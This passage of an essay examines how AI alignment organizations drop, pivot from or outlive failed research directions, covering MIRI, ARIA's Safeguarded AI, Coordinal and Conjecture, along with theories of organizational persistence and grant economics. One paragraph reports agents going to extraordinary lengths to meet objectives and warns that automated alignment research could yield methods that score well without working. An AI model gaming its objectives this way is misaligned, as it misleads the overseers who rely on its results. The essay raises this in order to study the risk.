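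Researchers also get little credit for reporting that something didn't work. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) noted "surprisingly few negative results" on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), despite many papers about them. A convincing negative result takes a lot of effort, since a skeptic can always say that the researchers used the method badly. It can also disappoint the people who find it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admitted that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and found the results discouraging before deciding that a careful negative result was still a contribution. DeepMind's team didn't think its findings were a good fit for a paper and published them as a less formal post. That may have been the right format, but academics who search only journals and conferences could easily miss it.

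Concern about donors is probably another reason groups stay silent, though this is harder to document. A group that ends one program usually has to ask the same people to fund the next, and admitting that the last idea failed makes that request uncomfortable. Even MIRI, which used the word "failed" in its longer update, reported only "less concrete progress than we expected" to the wider audience of its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). MIRI's candor doesn't seem to have done lasting damage, given the donations of 2026, but few groups have had enough money in reserve to wait several years to find out whether theirs would.

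Companies have other motives, which may include protecting trade secrets or avoiding bad publicity, and they don't owe outside donors a report. OpenAI issued its denial about the Preparedness team only because a newspaper had published a story the company disliked.

### Learning or survival?

An organization may change direction because it has learned something or because it is trying to survive, but its leaders almost always give the first reason. Suppose that Plumbline, the invented research group, drops its work on a small model that vetoes a larger one and starts testing models for dangerous abilities. If it does this halfway through a secure grant, after publishing tests in which the veto failed, it has probably learned something. Funding is probably the reason if the change comes a month after its main donor announces a fund for dangerous-ability tests, while Plumbline's reports still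 call the veto promising.

The timing of MIRI's changes suggests that it cared about more than survival. It had money both when it gave up the 2017 program and when it turned to advocacy. Through these changes, it dropped its largest program, lost experienced researchers, and risked the support of donors who had paid for mathematics. An organization that cared only about survival could have kept its research going and its donors happy for years, particularly since so few people could check the results.

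Other evidence is less favorable. In 2018 Soares did not name any result that would lead MIRI to stop, so nobody could later compare the decision with a standard set in advance. In 2020 MIRI listed several possible futures, including a more diverse set of research projects and an entirely new approach, but not closing. Bourgon's 2024 update describes MIRI as a place where people with shared concerns and intuitions work together, and recommends dropping any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. This flexibility is admirable, but it also means that no failed strategy could remove MIRI's reason to exist, as theories of why organizations persist would predict.

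Another question is whether someone starting from nothing would choose MIRI for the new job. Readers of the 2024 update asked how a group of theorists would succeed in politics, and Thiergart raised much the same doubt from inside the organization. MIRI responded mainly by hiring communications and governance staff. It carried over mostly its name, its savings and the reputations of Yudkowsky and Soares from the old programs. The reputations helped a lot, since few other people could have attracted as much attention with a book on the subject. The 2020 decision looks like real learning. The turn to advocacy looks sincere too, but the case for it depended much more on the judgment of a few leaders who had already lost hope in the alternatives.

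DeepMind's change is the easiest to accept as a response to evidence, because its experiment could have favored sparse autoencoders and the team had good reason to hope it would. The researchers also worked for a rich company that wanted interpretability research in general, so they could report that a simpler tool had beaten theirs and keep their jobs. At a nonprofit founded to develop sparse autoencoders, the same result would have threatened everyone's salary. Anthropic's team was similarly secure, although the company is also likely to keep funding work that helps with its current problems. Learning would be easier to distinguish from an interest in funding if the team reported in 18 months which of its new tools had caught problems that simpler methods missed.

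MIRI's current strategy will be harder to judge. Thiergart doubted that regulation would achieve much within three years. That period is nearly over, and governments have not agreed to a halt. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the US Senate. But Bourgon had warned from the start that the plan would probably fail, so its lack of success so far does not surprise the people running it. In his update, he did not name any result that would persuade them to stop.

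## What happens when frontier AI progress overtakes a direction?

MIRI and DeepMind dropped lines of research that had disappointed them, but a direction overtaken by frontier AI progress can lose its purpose even while the research is going well.

Typically, a group notices that the best general models can't do something alignment researchers need, such as running experiments unaided, and raises money to build a system that can. Meanwhile, AI companies train their next general models, mostly to please customers who want help with programming. If one of those models can do the task on its own, few people need the group's system, even if it works as planned.

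METR, the nonprofit that split from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, has measured how quickly this can happen. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold over a two-year grant.

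Suppose the best models can handle one-hour research tasks, and Plumbline, the hypothetical research group, sets out to build a system for eight-hour tasks. At METR's rate, general models will get there in three doublings, or just under 11 months. If Plumbline waits six months for a grant and spends three more hiring engineers, it has less than two months left to be useful. Targeting 80-hour tasks instead would give it only another year.

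Some directions have more time. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that has to be correct. Frontier models could take much longer to overtake a group whose results are hard to check or whose tool must almost never fail.

### ARIA's plan for a new organization

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program aimed to show that people could use very capable AI in systems like power grids without having to trust it. The plan relied on a "gatekeeper", a set of checks between the AI and the outside world.

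For a power grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model, with help from AI assistants, and set a limit on the acceptable chance of a blackout. A more powerful AI, sealed off from the outside world, would then design a controller and write a proof that it stayed within the limit. A separate program would check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The engineers would install the controller only if the proof passed, and they would include a simpler backup to take over if a later check failed.

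ARIA divided the work into tooling, machine learning and applications. The machine learning team would take an existing frontier model and train several versions of it to write the mathematical models, reason reliably from them, find the proofs and produce the controllers. ARIA's April call for bids, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each of which would spend three and a half months preparing a full proposal. One winner would then receive £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027.

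ARIA wanted a new kind of organization as well as the research. It set out the terms in June, in a second call with the same main title, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The winner had to be a UK-based nonprofit. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated nonprofit but could not run the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Bidders also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. A proposal could include up to 40 pages on the organization, including its board and security, and up to 10 on the technical questions.

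In one of those technical questions, ARIA asked bidders to predict how their measures of success would change over the two years, given both their own work and general improvements in AI.

### How ARIA stopped the award

Before ARIA had chosen a winner, Dalrymple, who directed the program, said in an interview that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, November 28, 2025). He now thought many of the capabilities he wanted would "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than he had hoped.

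Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every bid, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could halt the competition so close to its deadline. When he mentioned the likely outcome to ARIA's chief technology officer and to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, the technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. The deadline was October 1, so they probably made the decision around then, not in late November, when the interview appeared.

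Stopping was easy partly because the organization did not exist yet, and ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody. ARIA had committed at most £1 million to preparing bids, about 6% of the planned award. That figure understates the bidders' losses, because they had also been looking for outside donors, board members and staff.

Dalrymple relied on a forecast. He did not describe a test in which a general-purpose AI model wrote a sound mathematical model of a power grid or proved a controller safe, and progress on software tasks doesn't guarantee that AI can do either. But he only had to judge whether a new team, which would spend much of its first year hiring, would get far enough ahead of general-purpose AI by the end of 2027 to justify £18 million, not whether that AI could do the whole job. METR's later figures make that lead look unlikely.

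### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money into tooling. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised program thesis of May 2026, describes an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents produce software and designs with mathematical proofs of correctness. The toolkit includes a common language for describing systems, a database that checks proofs as agents add them, and ways for people to review the results.

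This is a better position for a small program. The machine learning team would have competed with each new general model, whereas a proof checker becomes more useful as models get better at finding proofs. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit, since a model can't satisfy a proof checker with code that only happens to pass a few tests. AI progress could still overtake the toolkit, because agents that write software this quickly could also write much of it. Ammann plans to revise the program's goals regularly as AI improves.

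The change soon affected the rest of the program. ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* program page that it would cancel a planned second call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and concentrate on cybersecurity. It let existing application projects run to their scheduled end and did not change the tooling contracts. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In 2026 she opened a new call for teams to build and verify security-critical software, and for other teams to attack it.

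Ammann gave a second reason for the new thesis. The original program was meant to help build international agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers, and she now thought that agreement was unlikely to come in time. ARIA wrote more bluntly on the program page that fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The second reason is that companies released capable models without the gatekeeper, which removed much of the point of showing that a gatekeeper was possible. The program's theory of how it would make AI safer had therefore largely failed, which is a separate problem from general models overtaking its machine learning work. On its *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects, ARIA attributes the cancellation to "a strategic pivot", which could refer to either problem or both.

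### Coordinal

Coordinal Research was a much smaller attempt to build something before the AI companies did, and it got as far as becoming a company. In its pitch on the funding site Manifund, it argued that AI was already speeding up work on AI capabilities and that safety research was lagging behind. It wanted to build tools for human researchers and systems that could do alignment research themselves. A user would ask the system to repeat a published experiment with some change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of its work.

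The founder started in late 2024 and published a frank postmortem in 2026. Grant applications in early 2025 failed, but an investor then provided $125,000 in exchange for a right to future shares. The founder parted with one co-founder in October 2025 and another in January 2026, both on good terms.

The founder then made a final attempt to show that the system worked, using RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR. A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a reference solution. Coordinal's average rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, with about $30,000 spent on computing. The underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed the same, so the gain came from the software around it.

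That is impressive for one person, but the average should be treated with some caution. Part of the rise came from fixing technical faults in the setup, and the founder excluded outliers. Coordinal also ran the full set about 17 times, adjusting the software as it went, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Only three of the seven results were well above the reference solution. Coordinal had lost its lead by the time of the postmortem, when AI companies were reporting equal or higher scores for newer models.

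The founder blamed several things besides the companies. The last column of the table is a judgment about how much each would have mattered if AI had been improving slowly.

| Cause | What happened | Would slower AI progress have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaken by companies | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made an early version of the software redundant and later gained features like those of another Coordinal tool | Yes |
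| Too little money | More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two salaries for more than six months | Partly, since a slow start would have cost less |
| Too many jobs | The founder ran the company, did the research and built the cloud systems, often alone | Partly |
| Little contact with users | In February 2026 a friend tried the app and couldn't work out how to use it | Probably not |
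| Co-founder splits | Each split took time, money and legal work | No |

Most of these are ordinary start-up problems, and the founder began the summary by saying that most start-ups fail. Fast AI progress made them more serious. The founder regretted not running the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months earlier, when the same scores would have stood out much more. In a slower field, a year spent building the wrong interface might have been recoverable.

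Lack of money only partly explains why Coordinal closed. Its founder already doubted the plan by late January, and by mid-February had decided to stop unless someone funded the work. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a one-year budget of $1 million, citing too little research experience. That budget was for a small team that would automate the replication of published research, a narrower project than the platform the founder had first planned. More money would probably have kept Coordinal open, but not to build that platform.

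Coordinal is now dormant. The founder kept the code and some cloud credits, and the investor's agreement will still apply if the company restarts.

Researchers at Anthropic have since done much of what Coordinal hoped to do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on an open alignment problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes similar agents that worked on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The agents' best training methods reduced these behaviors significantly while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Coordinal was therefore right that AI could soon do useful alignment research, even though its direction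 was overtaken.

### Conjecture

Conjecture, an alignment company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, is harder to classify. In 2023 it made cognitive emulation its main research direction. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the aim as building systems whose limits people could predict, which the company considered much easier than building a fully aligned general AI. This meant assembling an AI system from parts, each trained for a specific task, and using large language models sparingly. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* contrasts this with the usual path of training one model to be as general and powerful as possible and then giving it tools and open access.

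Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture project was ending. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. His move doesn't show whether cognitive emulation had failed, been overtaken or lost its funding.

General models could not have overtaken cognitive emulation in quite the way they overtook Coordinal. A better general model may take customers from a system built from small parts by doing their tasks more cheaply. But the general model's limits would be no easier to predict, and the research was meant to make a system's limits predictable.

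### Does a direction that companies take over still need independent work?

Coordinal's founder concluded that outsiders find it very hard to add anything because frontier AI companies build most safety tools sooner. That is probably true of tools the companies want for themselves, such as agents that can run experiments, because they have more computing power and earlier access to new models than any small nonprofit.

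Frontier labs have less reason to make it easy for others to check their automated alignment researchers. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), researchers need tools to inspect what these agents do and to judge whether the results are useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have all reported agents going to extraordinary lengths to meet an objective. An agent that does this while researching alignment could produce a method that scores well but doesn't work. Carlsmith strongly favors using AI for this work, but devotes his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* to the ways it could fail.

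Companies may also concentrate on the problems that are easiest to automate. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which is sensible because the agents need a score to optimize. Nobody has a good benchmark for whether a system much more capable than its supervisors is deceiving them. If automated research goes mainly to problems with benchmarks, outsiders could do more good by working on problems like this one that nobody can measure yet.

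ARIA's revised program points to another gap, because as AI takes over the search for proofs, more depends on whether people have specified the right requirements. Even a perfect proof that a controller keeps a grid's voltage within limits does not ensure that a hospital keeps its power if nobody wrote down that requirement. The judges in Ought's experiments had a similar problem when they approved arguments without noticing that key evidence was missing. Ammann adds that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it, and that a regulator who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the real system.

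A company can't fully meet that need by building better tools, since an outside check is valuable partly because it is independent of the company. A group like Plumbline could therefore move from building vetoes to auditing the companies' versions. That would require different funding and access to the companies' models, and some of the staff would probably rather build things.

The new models also make such work cheaper. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. A small group can now pay for access to much of what Coordinal spent 18 months trying to build and use it on questions the companies neglect. Groups whose main product is the tool are most at risk.

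## Do organizations outlive the reason they were founded?

Coordinal stopped work within months of its founder losing confidence in the plan. Many people who study organizations would find that surprising, because they expect members to find a reason to carry on once there are salaries, a budget and a reputation to protect. Researchers have explained this persistence in several ways, which lead to different predictions about what a group like Plumbline would do if its research direction failed.

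### Finding a new goal

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Thousands of volunteers collected small donations for it in a campaign called the March of Dimes, a name the charity later adopted. According to March of Dimes, the foundation funded research toward a vaccine for the next 17 years. In April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced that the Salk vaccine worked.

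When reporters asked O'Connor what the foundation would do next, he said it was considering mental health, but he later chose arthritis and birth defects, according to an oral history interview at Columbia University. The interviewee thought this was a great shame and didn't know why O'Connor had changed his mind. *March of Dimes begins* (Vigue, 2022) dates the change to 1958. By January 1960 the foundation had dedicated its first study center for birth defects, in Columbus, Ohio, but it still had to care for people with polio and remind others to get their shots, according to a column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960).

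Sociologists call it goal succession when an organization achieves or loses its original goal and adopts another. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes a 1957 book by David Sills, a Columbia researcher who studied the foundation's volunteers before it changed its goal. The vaccine removed the reason for the campaign, but the foundation still had local chapters, experienced volunteers and a public used to giving. All of these were useful for causes other than polio, and redirecting them was much easier than building a new charity. O'Connor's list of very different candidates suggests that he decided to keep the organization before he knew what its new goal would be.

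This foundation is one famous survivor, and people tend to forget charities that finished their work and closed. It had also succeeded, which made it easy to ask donors to fund something else, whereas a group whose method has failed has a harder time persuading them.

### Why organizations find it hard to change

Michael Hannan and John Freeman predicted nearly the opposite in their 1984 theory of structural inertia. They argued that customers, donors and governments prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account for how they did it. Reliability comes from fixed routines, which are hard to change, so the organizations that survive are often rigid, and they become more rigid as they grow older and larger.

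In this theory, an organization's core includes its stated goals, its form of authority, its main technology and the public it serves. Changing the core is dangerous even when the new plan is better, because staff have to learn new jobs and old supporters may leave before new ones arrive. For a while, the organization is as fragile as a new one. If Plumbline's veto method failed, Hannan and Freeman would expect the group to keep working on vetoes for too long, or to change late and then be at high risk of closing.

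In 1986, Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker tested this idea on voluntary social-service organizations in Toronto. They found that changes to the core tended to raise the risk of closure, while more peripheral changes tended to lower it. That supports part of the theory, but organizations in trouble are also more likely to attempt drastic changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra risk the changes caused.

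### Failing without closing

An organization can also continue for years while performing badly. Meyer and Zucker's *Permanently Failing Organizations* explains this by the different interests people have in it. Owners and funders mostly care about performance, while employees, clients and suppliers also want the organization to survive because it gives them an income or a service. When performance falls, owners and funders lose interest, but the others fight harder to keep the organization open because they would struggle to replace what it gives them. If they have enough power to prevent closure but not enough to fix the problem, the organization can stay open and keep failing.

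For Plumbline, this would mean that the staff and the summer school's students persuaded the university to keep the group going after its large donor stopped believing in the research. Meyer and Zucker's argument doesn't require anybody to be mistaken about the results, because the staff might know that the veto doesn't work and still want to keep their jobs.

### Do people put more money into their own failures?

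In a 1976 experiment on individual judgment, Barry Staw had students play an executive at a struggling company and give $10 million of extra research money to one of its two divisions. Half then read that their chosen division had recovered over the next five years, and half that it had declined while the other improved. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after learning that somebody else had made the first.

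*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that in Staw's experiment, students who had made the first funding choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money after bad results but 46.0% after good ones. The effect was weaker among students who had not made that choice. Staw concluded that people commit more to a failing course of action partly to justify having chosen it, a pattern now called escalation of commitment.

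*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2008) offers a simpler explanation. People who choose an option usually like it better, while a group that inherits someone else's choice includes some who don't. The people who chose it will therefore invest more on average, even if nobody feels a need to defend a past decision. This matters for alignment organizations because researchers usually join one pursuing a research direction they already favor.

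Staw's result has also proved hard to replicate. Armstrong and colleagues used his materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, 365 students reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers used Staw's original story with Polish participants and reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that people gave more money to the more promising division. FORRT's database entry on replications of Staw's experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support in a preregistered experiment.

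So the effect may be real, but it is too small and unreliable to justify assuming that founders will cling to failing ideas. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division should get the money. Giving more to the weaker one might have been sensible, for example if it had needed more investment all along.

### How long do government agencies last?

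The largest body of evidence on how long organizations last concerns US federal agencies. Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that about 85% of the agencies he identified as existing in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) studied 426 agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%.

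*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tracks the 63 federal bodies created during Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007. The yearly rates below are rough calculations from the published counts.

| Agencies | Followed until | Share that ended | Endings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
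| Created 1933–1936 (Boin and colleagues) | 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 1997 | 59% | 4% |

Kaufman and Lewis reach different results mostly because they studied different agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that began and ended in between. Boin and colleagues found that 54% of the New Deal bodies they studied lasted no more than 12 years, so these would not have appeared in either year. The agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list had also already survived their early years, and many performed basic functions of the state. He looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

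Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973 and absorbed by a new Economic Policy Board a year later. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created another board to do the commission's remaining work.

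The history of the Federal Energy Administration can support either answer. The government created the agency in 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo and expected to need it for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that it had become permanent by taking up the much larger goal of energy independence. A year later Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy. The agency had ended by Lewis's definition, but taxpayers were still paying for a permanent energy bureaucracy.

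Lewis is right that agencies are not immortal, but his results don't show that they end when their purpose does, and politics was a better predictor. An agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. Agencies created by law were only about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, presumably because Congress had to vote to abolish them. An obsolete agency can survive for decades if nobody powerful wants to end it. For example, the government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply airships, and Congress didn't move to end it until the mid-1990s.

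Some agencies did disappear along with the problem they addressed. Eight of the New Deal agencies provided Depression relief, and they lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the others. Relief was a narrow job with a visible end, and few alignment directions have such an end. Lewis excluded research institutions from his study, so his rates may not apply to them.

### How often do nonprofits close?

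Nonprofits seem to close less often than companies, and companies less often than US federal agencies. This ranking comes from the average rates in Glor (2013), which collected 33 studies of how often organizations end and kept 21 after removing biased samples and outliers. Glor had expected private companies to have the highest rate.

Some of that difference probably comes from how researchers count endings. They may count a government reorganization as an ending even if most of the staff keep their jobs, and treat a nonprofit with no staff as alive because nobody has dissolved it. Searing interviewed small charities and found errors in both directions. The estimate of 3% to 5% a year for established alignment groups is therefore normal for organizations generally, but may be a little high for nonprofits.

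Age is one of the better predictors of closure. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that a government agency's risk of ending was highest about five years after its creation. A new agency usually gets some time to prove itself before anyone tries to abolish it, and one that survives this period has often gained supporters. If donors treat alignment groups similarly, many groups are now reaching the age of highest risk, since almost two-thirds of those on McAleese's 2025 list began in 2022 or later.

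Recognition also seems to help organizations survive. Singh, Tucker and House found that the Toronto organizations were less likely to close if they had a charity registration number, a listing in the community directory or a large board. None of these is strong evidence of good work. In 1991, Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang suggested four signs that a charity is financially vulnerable: small reserves, few sources of income, thin surpluses and low administrative costs, which leave it little to cut before it has to cut programs. By these standards, a typical alignment group with one main donor is fragile even if its research is good.

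### Good reasons to continue

Continuing through losses can also be the right decision. In Avinash Dixit's 1989 model, a company has to pay to enter a market and would have to pay again if it left and returned. The price of its product changes unpredictably. The company should stay when the price first falls below its running costs, because staying lets it profit from a recovery without paying to enter again. It should leave only when the price has fallen so far that the chance of a recovery is no longer worth the losses. It should wait longer when the price is more uncertain.

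Suppose Plumbline costs $1.5 million a year and its results this year are worth only $1 million to its donors, a loss of $500,000. In a year, everyone will know whether the veto works on the next generation of AI models. There is a 50% chance that it will, in which case the research will be worth $2.5 million a year for three years, a total gain of $3 million after costs. Otherwise the group will close. Rebuilding the team after a closure would cost $2 million.

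- If Plumbline stays open, it loses $500,000 and has a 50% chance of gaining $3 million, so its expected gain is $1 million.
- If it closes now and rebuilds only if the news is good, it has a 50% chance of gaining $1 million ($3 million minus the cost of rebuilding), so its expected gain is $500,000.

Staying open is better, even though the group is losing money. If rebuilding cost nothing, closing would be better, with an expected gain of $1.5 million. If rebuilding costs $2 million, closing is better once the chance of good news falls below 25%.

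A research team is expensive to rebuild. Its members have learned to work together, they know which experiments have already failed, and they may not come back if they have found other jobs. But anyone can use this argument to justify another year, so it helps to ask what the team expects to learn and by when. Plumbline's calculation depends on a test that will settle the matter within a year. Without one, the group could lose $500,000 every year while its estimated chance of success stayed at an optimistic 50%.

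The argument also supports keeping a team together more than it supports keeping its research direction. If most of the value lies in nine people who work well together, they could preserve it by working on something else. Even if Plumbline would struggle to rebuild the team, the field may lose little if the researchers would do equally good work at other organizations. The Future of Humanity Institute's closure scattered a group that many of its members thought was more valuable together than apart, but this may not be true of a team that has spent three years on an unsuccessful tool.

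### Do these accounts fit alignment organizations?

Of the known alignment cases, MIRI is the closest to goal succession. It moved from building advanced AI to making it safe, and then to campaigning for a halt, with Yudkowsky as a leading figure throughout. Like the polio foundation, it had assets it could use for a new goal, mainly savings and well-known leaders.

It's unclear whether MIRI has outlived its reason to exist. It has if that reason was to solve alignment through mathematics, but if it was to prevent a disaster caused by AI, the job is unfinished and changing methods is sensible. The same ambiguity affects any organization with a broad mission. Few people would object if a cancer charity dropped a failed drug and tried another, but they might object if it used the donations to open a museum. MIRI's move from research to advocacy falls somewhere between these two cases, which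 may be why its donors could reasonably disagree about it.

Structural inertia fits less well. Arkose looks like an example, since its staff closed it rather than drastically change the program to attract money. But MIRI made its largest changes when it was about 20 years old, when change should have been among the hardest. Most alignment groups are also too young and small for rigid routines to be a serious obstacle. McAleese's figures imply an average of about nine full-time staff per technical organization, and a group that size can change its plans in a week if its members agree.

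There is no clear example of a permanently failing alignment organization. Ought still exists as a legal entity, but it does so little that hardly anyone depends on it, and keeping it dormant costs little compared with paying a team to continue work nobody believes in. At the Future of Humanity Institute, the people who wanted it to continue had money and were attached to their work, as Meyer and Zucker would expect, but the university controlled their contracts. Staff at small alignment groups usually have even less power over their donors. Permanent failure seems more likely inside a large organization that can keep a weak team for years without anyone examining its work closely.

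The cases also contain good evidence against escalation of commitment. MIRI's leaders gave up the 2017 program they had chosen, Ought's founders stopped running the experiments they had built the organization around, and the researchers who tested sparse autoencoders published negative results on a method they had hoped would succeed.

However, these examples are biased in the opposite direction from Kaufman's. He mostly saw agencies that lasted, while outsiders mostly hear about alignment directions that someone openly abandoned. A group that keeps funding a failing idea will describe it as promising, and outsiders may be unable to show otherwise. The published cases show that alignment researchers can abandon their own ideas, but not how many have failed to do so.

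### What keeps alignment groups going, and what stops them

Salaries are the most obvious reason to continue, but their effect depends on what other jobs the staff could get. A machine learning engineer at a failing nonprofit can often find a better-paid job at an AI company. Someone who has spent years on unusual mathematics has fewer options, as Demski found after MIRI let its agent foundations team go. Theoretical groups are therefore likely to hold on to their directions longer than experimental ones, especially since their results are also harder to test.

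Concern for reputation can discourage or encourage people to end a failed project. A founder known for one idea has a lot to lose by abandoning it, and may have recruited staff and donors who would feel misled. But researchers can earn respect by reporting a failure clearly, especially if their employer will keep paying them. Junior staff have less to fall back on, because their reputations may depend on the project succeeding.

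Broad mission statements help an organization survive by making almost any new plan look consistent with the old one. Ought's mission of improving reasoning covered both experiments on film reviews and software for drug companies. A narrower mission would have made the change more obvious, and the board might have had to explain what had happened to the research. But Ought would also have found it harder to move on to something better, so a broad mission is not necessarily a mistake.

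Financial reserves probably matter more than any of these factors. MIRI could spend several years looking for a new plan because it had millions of dollars in savings. Most alignment groups rely on a few donors and on grants that last a year or two, so they regularly have to persuade funders to keep supporting them. Few of them are therefore likely to survive for decades without a purpose, as the Federal Helium Reserve did.

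Frequent fundraising doesn't make organizations stop at the right time. AI Safety Support closed partly because a donor ran short of cash, and its staff could not tell whether the cause was the shortage or a judgment on their work. In Dixit's terms, a short grant can force a group to close during a temporary loss, and the field then has to pay to rebuild it if the idea turns out to be good. Short grants may also do little to stop a persuasive founder who can always say the next version will work.

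An alignment group whose research direction has failed may soon find it easier to carry on. If donations come to exceed what existing organizations can use, as the Transformative AI Fund expects, such a group could more easily build up reserves and recruit for a new goal, as the polio foundation did. This would help more groups survive bad luck, but it would also let more of them avoid admitting that their original idea had not worked.

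## Do grants to existing groups end more easily, and what is that worth?

A funder who wants to try a new research direction can found an organization for it or give a grant to an existing group, such as a university lab or a nonprofit with several programs. One argument for the grant is that it can end without anyone having to close an organization. If the direction fails, the funder declines to renew, the money runs out on a date known from the start, and the researchers go back to their other work. An organization founded for the same direction has a board, a payroll and a name, and the people running it may find reasons to keep it going.

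The argument is right that a funder has to do almost nothing to end a grant to an existing group. But it leaves out what happens to the people on the grant and whether anyone stops working on the research direction.

### Letting a grant lapse or cutting it short

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, normally ends its support for a project by letting the grant lapse, but in 2025 it also cancelled many grants partway through. Oliveira (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, counted 2,291 active grants terminated between February and August. The NIH took back $2.45 billion of the $5.08 billion it had committed to them. Labs had already spent the rest, nearly 52%, and Oliveira thinks most of that spending was probably wasted because the work stopped too early.

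The NIH also issued fewer new grants, with 12,588 in 2025 compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025). This shortfall of about 3,500 is larger than the number of terminations, and the NIH didn't have to revoke any grants to produce it. Nobody can list the missing projects, because they were never funded.

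Letting a grant lapse usually wastes less than cancelling it, because researchers who know the end date can finish their experiments and look for other work. A funder who loses confidence in an alignment direction halfway through a grant will often do better to wait for the end date, unless the research is harmful or most of the money is still unspent. ARIA could stop its £18 million award with little waste because it had not yet chosen a winner.

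### Promises that outlast the grant

Some commitments outlast the grant that led to them. A US PhD typically takes five years or more, while many alignment grants last one or two. Universities make their own commitments to PhD students (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*), so the end of a professor's grant doesn't necessarily end a student's support.

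Suppose Plumbline's university admits two students because the group has a two-year grant for its veto research, and promises each of them five years of support at $80,000 a year. If the funder doesn't renew the grant, the university still owes each student three more years of support, or $480,000 in total. It can pay them to teach or move them to another professor's project. But the students have spent two years on vetoes and may want to finish their theses on the subject. In that case, the funder stops paying on schedule, but somebody else pays for up to three more years of work in a direction that the funder thinks has failed.

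Funders themselves don't always stop on the planned date. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists the purpose as about one year of operational support. The funder had last supported the center six months earlier. In July 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, received $423,500 for its AI safety policy work, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*.

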